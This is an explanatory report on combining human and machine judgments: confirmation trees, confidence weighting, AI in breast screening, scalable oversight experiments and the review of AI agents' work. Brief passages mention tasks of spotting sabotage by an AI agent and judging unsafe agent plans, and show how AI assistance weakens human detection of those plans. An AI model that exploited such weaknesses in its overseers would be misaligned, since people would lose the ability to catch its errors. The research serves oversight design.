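To count the machine's answer as a vote, the controller has to start from the odds before the machine classifies the case. Suppose one skin lesion in ten is a melanoma, and a program labels 85 percent of melanomas and 85 percent of benign lesions correctly. Out of 1,000 lesions, it labels 220 as melanoma, 135 of them wrongly, and 780 as benign, 15 of them wrongly. The base error rate is therefore 61 percent for melanoma labels and 1.9 percent for benign labels, although the program is wrong 15 percent of the time overall. A controller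 should therefore keep a separate base error rate for each kind of machine output.

The same goes for a confidence score. Facebook's CLARA treated machine scores as answers from an artificial reviewer, which is sound as long as the starting odds don't already reflect the score. A second program that checks the first one's work can also add a real vote, but only to the extent that the two programs make different mistakes.

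The machine's answer can also enter the calculation through a reviewer who sees it and copies it. If the company measured that reviewer's detection rate on blind test items, the controller will count the copied answer as new evidence, although it only repeats the machine's vote. Measuring the rate with the machine's answer on the screen avoids this, because copying then lowers the measured rate.

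### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree, which gives the machine one vote. A person and the machine answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands. If they differ, a second person decides. This is a three-way majority vote in which the machine replaces one of the people.

Let p be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the machine. The verdict is right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

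accuracy = p × m + p × (1 − m) × p + (1 − p) × m × p

The procedure always uses one person, and uses a second only after a disagreement:

people per case = 2 − [p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m)]

If people are right 80 percent of the time and the machine 85 percent, the tree is right 91.2 percent of the time and uses 1.29 people per case on average. A majority of three people, with the third answering only if the first two disagree, is right 89.6 percent of the time and uses 2.32 people on average. The tree's benefit is therefore mainly that it needs less human labour. If the machine were only as accurate as the people, the two methods would be equally accurate, but the tree would still need one fewer person per case on average.

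Out of 1,000 cases, the first person and the machine agree on 710, and 30 of those shared answers (4 percent) are wrong. The second person settles the 290 cases where they disagree and gets 58 (20 percent) wrong. A controller that needs an error probability for each case should therefore record whether the verdict came from agreement or from the second person.

The weights from Bayes' rule show when equal votes are good enough. A person who is right 80 percent of the time has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39, and a machine that is right 85 percent of the time has a weight of 1.73. The machine outweighs one person but not two, so a plain majority gives the same verdict as the best weighted vote. Above 94 percent accuracy, the machine outweighs two people together, and following it every time is more accurate than letting them overrule it.

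These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which makes the tree a poor choice for the payments example. The machine has already approved every payment that reaches a reviewer, so the tree would block a payment only if both people flagged it. It would let through 36 wrong payments and block 9 right ones. With 1,170 reviews, the total cost would be 4,860 per 1,000 payments, compared with 3,900 for a single reviewer whose flag is final.

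If the machine gives a probability instead of a bare answer, the company can get round this by choosing how high the probability must be before the machine votes "flag". With a threshold so low that the machine flags everything, one person's flag is enough to block a case, whereas both people must flag it if the threshold is so high that the machine flags nothing. Thresholds in between give intermediate mixtures of missed errors and false alarms. In each of six data sets, Berger and colleagues found at least one threshold that did better than a human majority on both kinds of error.

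### How it did on real decisions

The six datasets came from earlier studies in which people had answered independently and the right answers were known. Berger and colleagues placed the machine's answer between every possible pair of human answers and worked out what the tree would have decided.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images taken through a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 points |
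| Melanoma, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Whether a defendant would be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

The tree also used 28 to 44 percent fewer people than the majority vote of three, and it was more accurate than majority votes of 15 people. The researchers had chosen the machine's setting to suit the tree, but the gains remained when they chose it using some cases and tested it on others. Except for the dermatologists, most of the people were online volunteers or paid participants, so a company with trained reviewers might gain less.

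In all six tasks, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree. This was true even for rearrest, where the machine was a formula using only the defendant's age and number of earlier crimes, and was only slightly better than the people.

Shared errors explain much of this. In Berger and colleagues' model of correlation, the machine and the second person each repeat the first person's answer in some share of cases and otherwise answer independently. The table applies the model to people who are right 80 percent of the time and a machine that is right 85 percent of the time, using Cohen's kappa to measure dependence.

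| Dependence | Tree | Majority of three people | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.6% | 85% |
| Kappa of 0.5 between people | 85.6% | 82.4% | 85% |
| The same, plus 0.3 between person and machine | 84.3% | 82.4% | 85% |

Dependence between the two people reduces the accuracy of the combined answer the most. When the first person is wrong and the machine is right, the machine's answer wins only if the second person agrees with it. If people tend to get the same cases wrong, the second person often repeats the first one's mistake. In five of the six tasks, people's answers depended more on each other's than on the machine's. This is why replacing a person with a machine helped, and why the remaining two people could still make the combined answer less accurate than the machine's alone.

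### Why keep the people

If only accuracy on past cases mattered, an organisation with one of these six tasks should let the machine decide alone. Berger and colleagues argue against this because people prefer decisions with serious personal consequences to stay in human hands, laws such as the EU's AI Act and professional guidelines call for accountability, and AI systems can fail in unexpected ways. The tree ensures that at least one person has independently reached every final decision.

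The first two reasons would hold however accurate the machine was. The third is protection against machine faults, which can mean a few more mistakes when the machine is working well. Suppose the machine is right 95 percent of the time and people 80 percent, with independent errors. The tree is then right 94.4 percent of the time, so it makes six more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the machine alone. If a fault cuts the machine's accuracy to 50 percent, the tree is still right 80 percent of the time and makes 300 fewer mistakes per 1,000 than the machine alone. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, the protection is worth having if the fault affects more than about 2 percent of cases. The fault would also be easy to notice, because the share of cases going to a second person would rise from 23 to 50 percent.

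This protection depends on people answering before they see the machine's answer, and on the controller counting that first answer even if they later change it, as many physicians did in the heart-sound experiment.

The six comparisons are also a reason not to assume that human review always improves a decision. A company that uses human reviewers for legal or ethical reasons should still check whether they are adding errors, and on which cases. The tree makes the second person's answer final no matter how confident the machine was, and a rule that takes that confidence into account can do better.

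### Weighting by confidence

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The researchers had distorted the photographs with four levels of noise. For each photograph, people chose one category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the programs gave a probability for every category.

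The researchers' model assumes that each person or program has a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the right one. It estimates how strongly the scores separate right categories from wrong ones, and how far two sources' scores rise and fall together. For a person with strength h, a machine with strength m and a correlation of ρ between them, the strength of the best combination is:

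combined strength = √[(h² + m² − 2 × ρ × h × m) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Two people with a strength of 1 each therefore have a combined strength of 1.08, while a person and an equally strong program have a combined strength of 1.20. Treating the two people as independent would give 1.41, because the evidence they share would be counted twice.

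A less accurate machine can therefore be more useful than a second person. Suppose a person choosing between two options is right 80 percent of the time. At these correlations, adding a machine helps more than adding another such person if the machine is right at least 75 percent of the time. Once the machine is right more than 86 percent of the time, pairing it with an equally accurate machine works better than pairing it with the person. Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow range in their experiments. A person and a program together beat both two people and two programs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate.

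Outside that band, a person can still improve on a single machine. With the right weights, the combination can't be less accurate on average than its better member, because the weights can reduce the weaker member's influence to zero. Votes of fixed size can't do this, which is why the confirmation tree was less accurate than the machine alone.

Much of the improvement came from using the confidence of both people and programs. On the noisiest photographs, combining the answers alone gave 63.6 percent accuracy. Adding people's confidence raised this to 68.6 percent, and adding the programs' probabilities instead raised it to 70.7 percent. Using both, along with a correction for the categories that people and programs each tended to confuse, raised accuracy to 74.8 percent. On the clearest photographs, the same additions raised it from 89.5 to 93.3 percent.

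The model needs photographs with known answers to estimate all these quantities, and it takes a lot of computation. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes is more likely:

log odds of an answer = sum over members of (weight × confidence, positive if the member chose that answer and negative if not)

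The program learns one weight per member from cases with known answers, and can combine any number of members. It was more accurate than the earlier model on the photographs and ran in seconds. The researchers also tested it on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each with one real abstract and one with altered results. Three language models were slightly better than human experts at picking the real one, yet adding a person improved every team of models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer helped reliably.

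In the photograph task, by contrast, the programs were nearly always very confident, and using their confidence in the regression didn't help. Yáñez and colleagues chose language models only a little better than the experts (versions of Llama 2, from 2023) because they expected a person to add little to a far superior machine. Current models are much stronger, so a company can't assume it would see the same gains.

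### Weighting by past performance

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on medical diagnosis, where questions have thousands of possible answers. They used 2,133 written case descriptions and 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Software then matched different names for the same disease.

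A diagnosis scores the source's weight divided by its rank on that source's list, and its scores from all the lists are added. Suppose two physicians with a weight of 1 and a language model with a weight of 1.4 each put a different diagnosis first, but all put pulmonary embolism second. Embolism scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.7, which is higher than the score of any first choice.

The weights come from a fifth of the cases, and every source starts at 1. When the measure is simply whether a source got a case right, each right answer raises its weight by:

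increase = number of sources that were wrong ÷ total number of sources

The rule rewards knowledge that the other sources lack. In a group of three, a source gains 0.67 if it alone is right and nothing if all three are right. Many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases, so all of them shared one weight. Mixed groups generally beat single physicians and single models even with equal weights, so a company with little data on its reviewers could start with equal weights.

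Four of the five language models were better than the average physician, but adding one physician improved the results of all five. The right diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30 to 38 percent of these missed cases, most often in first place, and groups of five physicians listed it in 55 to 65 percent.

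The physicians and the models rarely made the same wrong diagnosis, so their wrong votes were split among different diagnoses while their correct votes added up. Wrong votes can't split this way when the only possible answers are approve and flag, because a person and a machine that are both wrong must have given the same answer. This is another reason to ask reviewers for their own answers where the task allows it.

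Zöller and colleagues warn that their results may overstate the benefit in a clinic. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which probably left out many routine ones. The study also used language models from 2023 and early 2024.

Weighting can also apply to parts of a decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, had an AI rate about 3,400 conference papers on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, then used human ratings only for the aspects where they would most improve the prediction of a paper's final score. With 20 to 30 percent of the human ratings, the method predicted final scores about as well as with all the ratings. But the final scores came from human reviewers, so the experiment measured agreement with people's judgment, not whether that judgment was right.

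### AI as the second reader of a mammogram

Breast screening has tried these arrangements on a far larger scale. Germany's programme detected only about 70 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with ordinary double reading and a meeting to settle doubtful cases, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to add AI, distinguishes between using it as an independent second reader, to sort examinations before anyone reads them, and to show its marks to radiologists as they read.

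When the AI reads independently, the procedure closely resembles the confirmation tree. Warren and colleagues tested this on the past examinations of 50,000 women, with 22 readers arbitrating the 8,732 cases that required it. After arbitration, one person plus the AI was no worse than two people, within a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, and required less work from radiologists. The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were found to have cancer at or before the next screening.

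Figures for a different system suggest that arbitrators should take a recall seriously even when only the AI makes it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's AI with first readers on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The AI detected 54.1 percent of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, and the first readers detected 43.7 percent. Specificity was 94.3 percent for the AI and 95.2 percent for the first readers. At these rates, a recall by either one, considered alone, multiplies the odds of cancer by about nine. If their errors are independent, the odds rise 5.6-fold when only the AI recalls a woman and 4.4-fold when only the first reader does.

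In a simulation, replacing the second reader with Google's AI cut reading time by 32 percent and increased cancer detection by 17.7 percent. Results like these depend on assumptions about what would have happened to women whom only the AI would have recalled, since nobody examined them further at the time.

The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm avoided that problem by using the AI during live screening of 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI read every examination, and a high AI score could send a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had marked it. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that one radiologist plus the AI performed comparably to two radiologists. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two alone.

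Other programmes let the AI add a check but never remove one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a British study, GEMINI, in which two or three senior readers looked again whenever the human verdict was "no recall" but the AI's was "recall". This adds work, but it suits a task where missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look.

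### AI that decides how many people look

An AI can estimate the odds of cancer before anyone reads the images, instead of casting a vote, and the controller can assign more readers where the odds are higher. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this kind of reading or to ordinary double reading. In the first group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. About 90 percent of examinations went to one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

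*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, while the reading workload fell by 44 percent. For the first 80,033 women, *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim recall rates of 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without, and a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent in both groups.

Detecting more cancers at screening is worthwhile only if it spares women harm later. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible range for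 the difference ran from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, which just met the trial's requirement to rule out a 20 percent increase.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. The lower interval cancer rate alone would have raised it to only about 76 percent. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused illness, the higher sensitivity overstates the benefit. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

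MASAI also can't show how much of the effect came from the allocation of readers. Radiologists in the AI group shared fewer examinations, but they also saw the AI's marks on the images, so the extra detections may come mainly from the marks.

A German study, PRAIM, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and the 119 radiologists taking part could choose each time whether to use an AI viewer. The viewer labelled 59 percent of the examinations in the AI group as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination clear but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, the viewer showed a "safety net" alert.

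Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. The alert appeared only after the radiologist's own reading, which partly protected that first judgment from anchoring, but the "normal" labels were visible from the start. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled "normal" and 67 seconds on the others.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Before adjustment it was 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the adjusted difference comes from the adjustment itself. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists tended to use the AI viewer for easier examinations.

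Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. In the AI group, this would have missed 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations and avoided 1,905 recalls. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than with ordinary reading, and recalls 15 percent lower.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested such a rule. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI labelled low-risk examinations as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by cancer.fr, workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, whereas the German calculation had predicted a fall. Radiologists may be more willing to recall a woman when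 they know that the AI has already removed the low-risk cases, and a calculation from old readings can't capture that change in behaviour.

| Programme | Readers per examination with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Recalls | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (randomised) | One, or two for the highest score | 5.0 and 6.4 | 2.0% and 2.2% (interim) | −44% |
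| PRAIM, Germany (observational) | Two | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.83% and 3.74% | Two readings as before |
| Córdoba, Spain (paired trial) | None for low risk, two for the rest | 6.3 and 7.3 | +14.8% | −63.6% |
| Denmark (not randomised) | AI-assisted double reading | 7.0 and 8.2 | About −20% | −33.5% |

The Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The four programmes used different software and recall practices, so the rows don't show which rule is best, but they all show that detection can rise while people do the same amount of reading or less.

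When examinations are sorted this way, fewer people read the ones with cancers that the AI underrates. On Norwegian data, the software version that MASAI used gave its highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, the remaining 12.9 or 6.5 percent would get one reader instead of two. Both versions gave the highest score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so the newer one would not have sent more of these cancers, which radiologists had missed, to a second reader.

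How much weight the machine's answer deserves can also vary from place to place. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites on 9,266 new cases, without affecting any woman's care, its scores were distributed differently from those in the earlier data. The threshold that had worked on the old mammograms no longer fitted, and the researchers concluded that it had to be reset before the system's answers could count.

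## Decisions that reviewers cannot judge unaided

Combining answers works only if each answer carries some evidence. Payments clerks, for example, may be unable to tell whether a bank has priced a complicated derivative correctly. Reviewers who can't tell flag wrong decisions about as often as right ones, so their answers don't change the estimated probability of error, however many reviewers the controller asks. If the error looks convincing to laypeople, most reviewers will be wrong, and by Condorcet's theorem adding reviewers will then make the majority vote less accurate.

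### What voting adds when knowledge is missing

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had over 420 online participants answer questions without help, and compared single answers with the majority answer from up to three people.

| Task | One person | Majority | AI model (GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a web search | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
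| Graduate-level science | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

Voting added 11 points where many people could find the answer, and almost nothing where few could.

How much combining answers helps also depends on what the reviewers lack. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) combined four people's answers, weighted by confidence. On exam questions from many subjects, accuracy rose from 57 to 66 percent, probably because different people knew different things. On questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult, it rose only from 49 to 50 percent, because combining answers can't make up for everyone lacking the time to read the story.

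Reviewers who can't judge a decision usually ask an expert, but for some machine decisions no expert is good enough, or none is available. Checking doesn't always require the skill to do the work. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) points out that a student can confirm a result they could not have produced if there is an easy check, such as putting the solution back into the equation. But unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, where AI is most useful, often have no such check, and reviewing the work takes as much competence as producing it. When there is neither a suitable expert nor an easy check, the remaining option is to help the reviewers.

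### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems reliably even when they match or outperform people at the task. The supervision can be labels, scores or criticism. In most proposals, people use an AI assistant that they cannot fully trust, which may be the same system they are checking.

Researchers need right answers to test such a method, and nobody has them for a superhuman system. Ajeya Cotra therefore proposed "sandwiching" in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers with the AI's help, and the experts only mark the results at the end.

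Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could chat freely with a language model before answering, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. On the exam questions, people with the model were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for people alone and 66 percent for the model at its best. On the story questions, the figures were 77, 49 and 67 percent. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and results from four people per task. The researchers had left out a fifth person in each group who did far better unaided than the others.

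The combined answers were much less reliable than their confidence levels suggested. The researchers combined them by multiplying the probabilities that participants gave, as if the participants' errors were independent. This produced the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 exam questions, where about one answer should have been wrong but about 16 were.

### Knowing the answer or deferring

People using a model can score higher than either would alone, even if they never check its answers. Suppose they know 43 percent of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. They will get about 57 percent right, as the participants did on the exam questions without the model. If they copy the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model is also right 57 percent of the time, their accuracy rises to about 76 percent, close to what the experiment found. This assumes that the model does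 as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. If it does worse on those, some of the improvement in the experiment must have come from checking.

In *Confirmation Bias*, a paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found signs of this strategy in the original transcripts. On the exam questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they ended in a right answer and 5.6 when they ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, but not in the story task, where people could rarely know the answer beforehand. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that talking to the model was useless. But it is consistent with people answering what they know and deferring to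 the model on the rest, where they wouldn't catch its errors.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and the people using it were right 69 percent of the time. A second group, who also saw the model's arguments for both options, was right 73 percent of the time, not significantly different from the model's own accuracy.

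The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first stated how likely each of the two answers was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

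Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. People would have scored 75 percent by accepting all of GPT-4's answers, so their hours of research made them no more accurate.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4, and took that as support for its answer. The guidance contributed to the problem, since experts judged only 39 percent of its questions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

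Stating their own view first did not protect these participants, because most had no sound basis for one. A controller gains nothing by recording a reviewer's blind answer if the reviewer was guessing.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In a larger study, people and an AI together did get better results than either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations, and three trained fact-checkers had voted on the right answer for each. The paper uses the term "amplified oversight" instead of "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can also mean checking a large number of outputs.

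They also trained an AI rater for the same task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the rater's confidence.

In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences unaided, giving each sentence 5.5 ratings on average. Individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time (84.7 percent in the paper's appendix). The AI rater was right 87.7 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for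 the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

With this routing, reviewers never see the AI's confident mistakes. By these figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 that it was confident about. Even perfect reviewers could therefore not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5 percent.

The second round tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for the AI itself. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none of it. Accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It rose from 67.3 to 73.3 percent on the 280 sentences.

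Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well improved people's judgments when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Treating the AI's verdict as the machine decision and a rater's disagreement as a flag gives the usual two rates. The paper gives no exact detection rate for the full output, so the one in the table is calculated from the other figures.

| What reviewers saw | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Error probability after one approval |
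|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 61.5% | 28.7% | 26% |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 23% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | about 45% | 14% | about 30% |

The AI's verdicts on these sentences were wrong 39.5 percent of the time before review. Approval from people who had seen the AI's full output was weaker evidence that a verdict was correct than approval from people who had seen none of it, even though those with the full output were slightly more accurate overall (69.8 percent against 67.3). A company that chose its review screen by average accuracy could therefore get less trustworthy approvals. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone had no statistically clear effect.

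When human raters had quotations to help them and several people rated each sentence, the majority was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Routing then reached 91.3 percent overall, the study's best result. However, people from the earlier rounds could join this group of 264, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to overstate how well a method works.

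In a third round, with about 470 people in each group, practice had raised unaided individual accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Routing still raised accuracy, to 90.3 percent, but the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Help that suits new reviewers may therefore need to be replaced as they learn. A bonus that doubled the hourly pay of accurate raters did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI's verdict.

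Routing by confidence has worked less well on other tasks. Xu and colleagues combined people with GPT-5-mini on 1,586 questions and raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in choosing which questions to send to people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best routing rule for each, chosen after the fact, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Always choosing whichever source was right would have added more than ten points, but the routing rules could not be used to identify the questions where the human answers would help.

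### One assistant for every reviewer

An AI assistant can make each reviewer more accurate and still make a panel's mistakes more alike. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of tasks, with and without AI help. One kind of help showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5 percent without help and 61.7 percent with it. But people's accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions that the AI model got right when it answered alone, and fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on questions it got wrong.

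A second kind of help, splitting questions into parts, had a similar effect. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Offering alternatives did little to prevent the problem. In two of the datasets, when the model's first choice was wrong but the right answer was on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11 to 16 percent of the time.

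Suppose a company has 100 wrong payments that are hard to judge, and each reviewer catches 60 of them unaided. With an assistant's advice, each reviewer catches 80. The advice is right on 80 of the payments, of which reviewers catch 92 percent, and wrong on the other 20, of which they catch 32 percent. Apart from the effect of the shared advice, reviewers make errors independently.

| Three reviewers | Missed if one flag blocks | Missed under majority rule |
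|---|---|---|
| All unaided | 6.4 | 35 |
| One aided, two unaided | 3.2 | 26 |
| Two aided, one unaided | 3.9 | 18 |
| All aided by the same assistant | 6.3 | 17 |
| All aided, each by an independent assistant | 0.8 | 10 |

When one flag is enough to block a payment, giving all three reviewers the same assistant is hardly better than giving it to none of them, even though it makes each reviewer much more accurate. Taking the assistant away from one reviewer cuts missed errors from 6.3 to 3.9. A company that blocks on one flag should therefore keep at least one reviewer unaided, provided that person can judge the case without help. Under majority rule, it is better to give all three the assistant, because a single unaided reviewer who spots an error gets outvoted.

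The last row shows the benefit of using a different assistant for each reviewer, but real AI models' errors are not independent. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two leading models, compared with 0.41 between those of people and a model. Using a different model can still matter more than using a stronger one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from another developer's family detected errors on exam questions as well as a much stronger model did. A stronger checker did help on open-answer trivia questions.

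Ordinary monitoring may not reveal errors that the reviewers share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that using AI to check AI can make the measured share of verified work look stable while correlated errors accumulate. A controller should therefore count how often all the reviewers miss the same test item.

### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent's work can be hard to judge because there is so much of it. The agent may visit dozens of web pages before answering, and the mistake may be in one of them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display that showed the agent's steps alongside the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four results with this display and four with an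 ordinary one. Half of the results were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display, and that the new one's only benefit to accuracy was two fewer false alarms. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271. But when participants accepted a wrong result, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, because they appeared whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent was wrong.

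A controller that gives more weight to confident approvals would have done worse with the new display. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A clear summary makes the process look more reasonable without making the result more accurate.

AI help can also weaken the detection of dangerous actions. In one of the datasets used by Shi and colleagues, people judge whether an agent's plan is safe. On detailed unsafe plans, the majority of three unaided people was right 89.7 percent of the time. With the two kinds of AI help, this fell to 81.2 and 84.9 percent, though people got better at recognising safe plans. The first kind almost doubled the share of unsafe plans judged safe, from 10.3 to 18.8 percent.

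Evidence on longer tasks is scarce. Nearly all the oversight experiments that Jarmak draws on predate agents that work for long periods. Jarmak cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week, all subject to human review. That number doesn't show how carefully people read the changes or how many they reject.

### Dividing a question among specialists

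If nobody can judge the whole decision, several people may each be able to judge a part. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, 2025) use such answers to measure the accuracy of an AI system that chooses among several options. For each question, the controller picks one option at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is the right answer. Most replies will be no, and each no rules out one option.

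When the AI's answer is wrong, it coincides with the ruled-out option once in every K − 1 cases, where K is the number of options. When its answer is right, the two never coincide. Its accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers that a specialist ruled out

With four options, if specialists rule out 5 percent of the AI's answers, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85 percent. This estimate needs more answers to be as precise as one based on full answer keys, because ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one. It needs 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many, where K is the number of options. That is 3.4 times as many here, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right 20 percent of the time.

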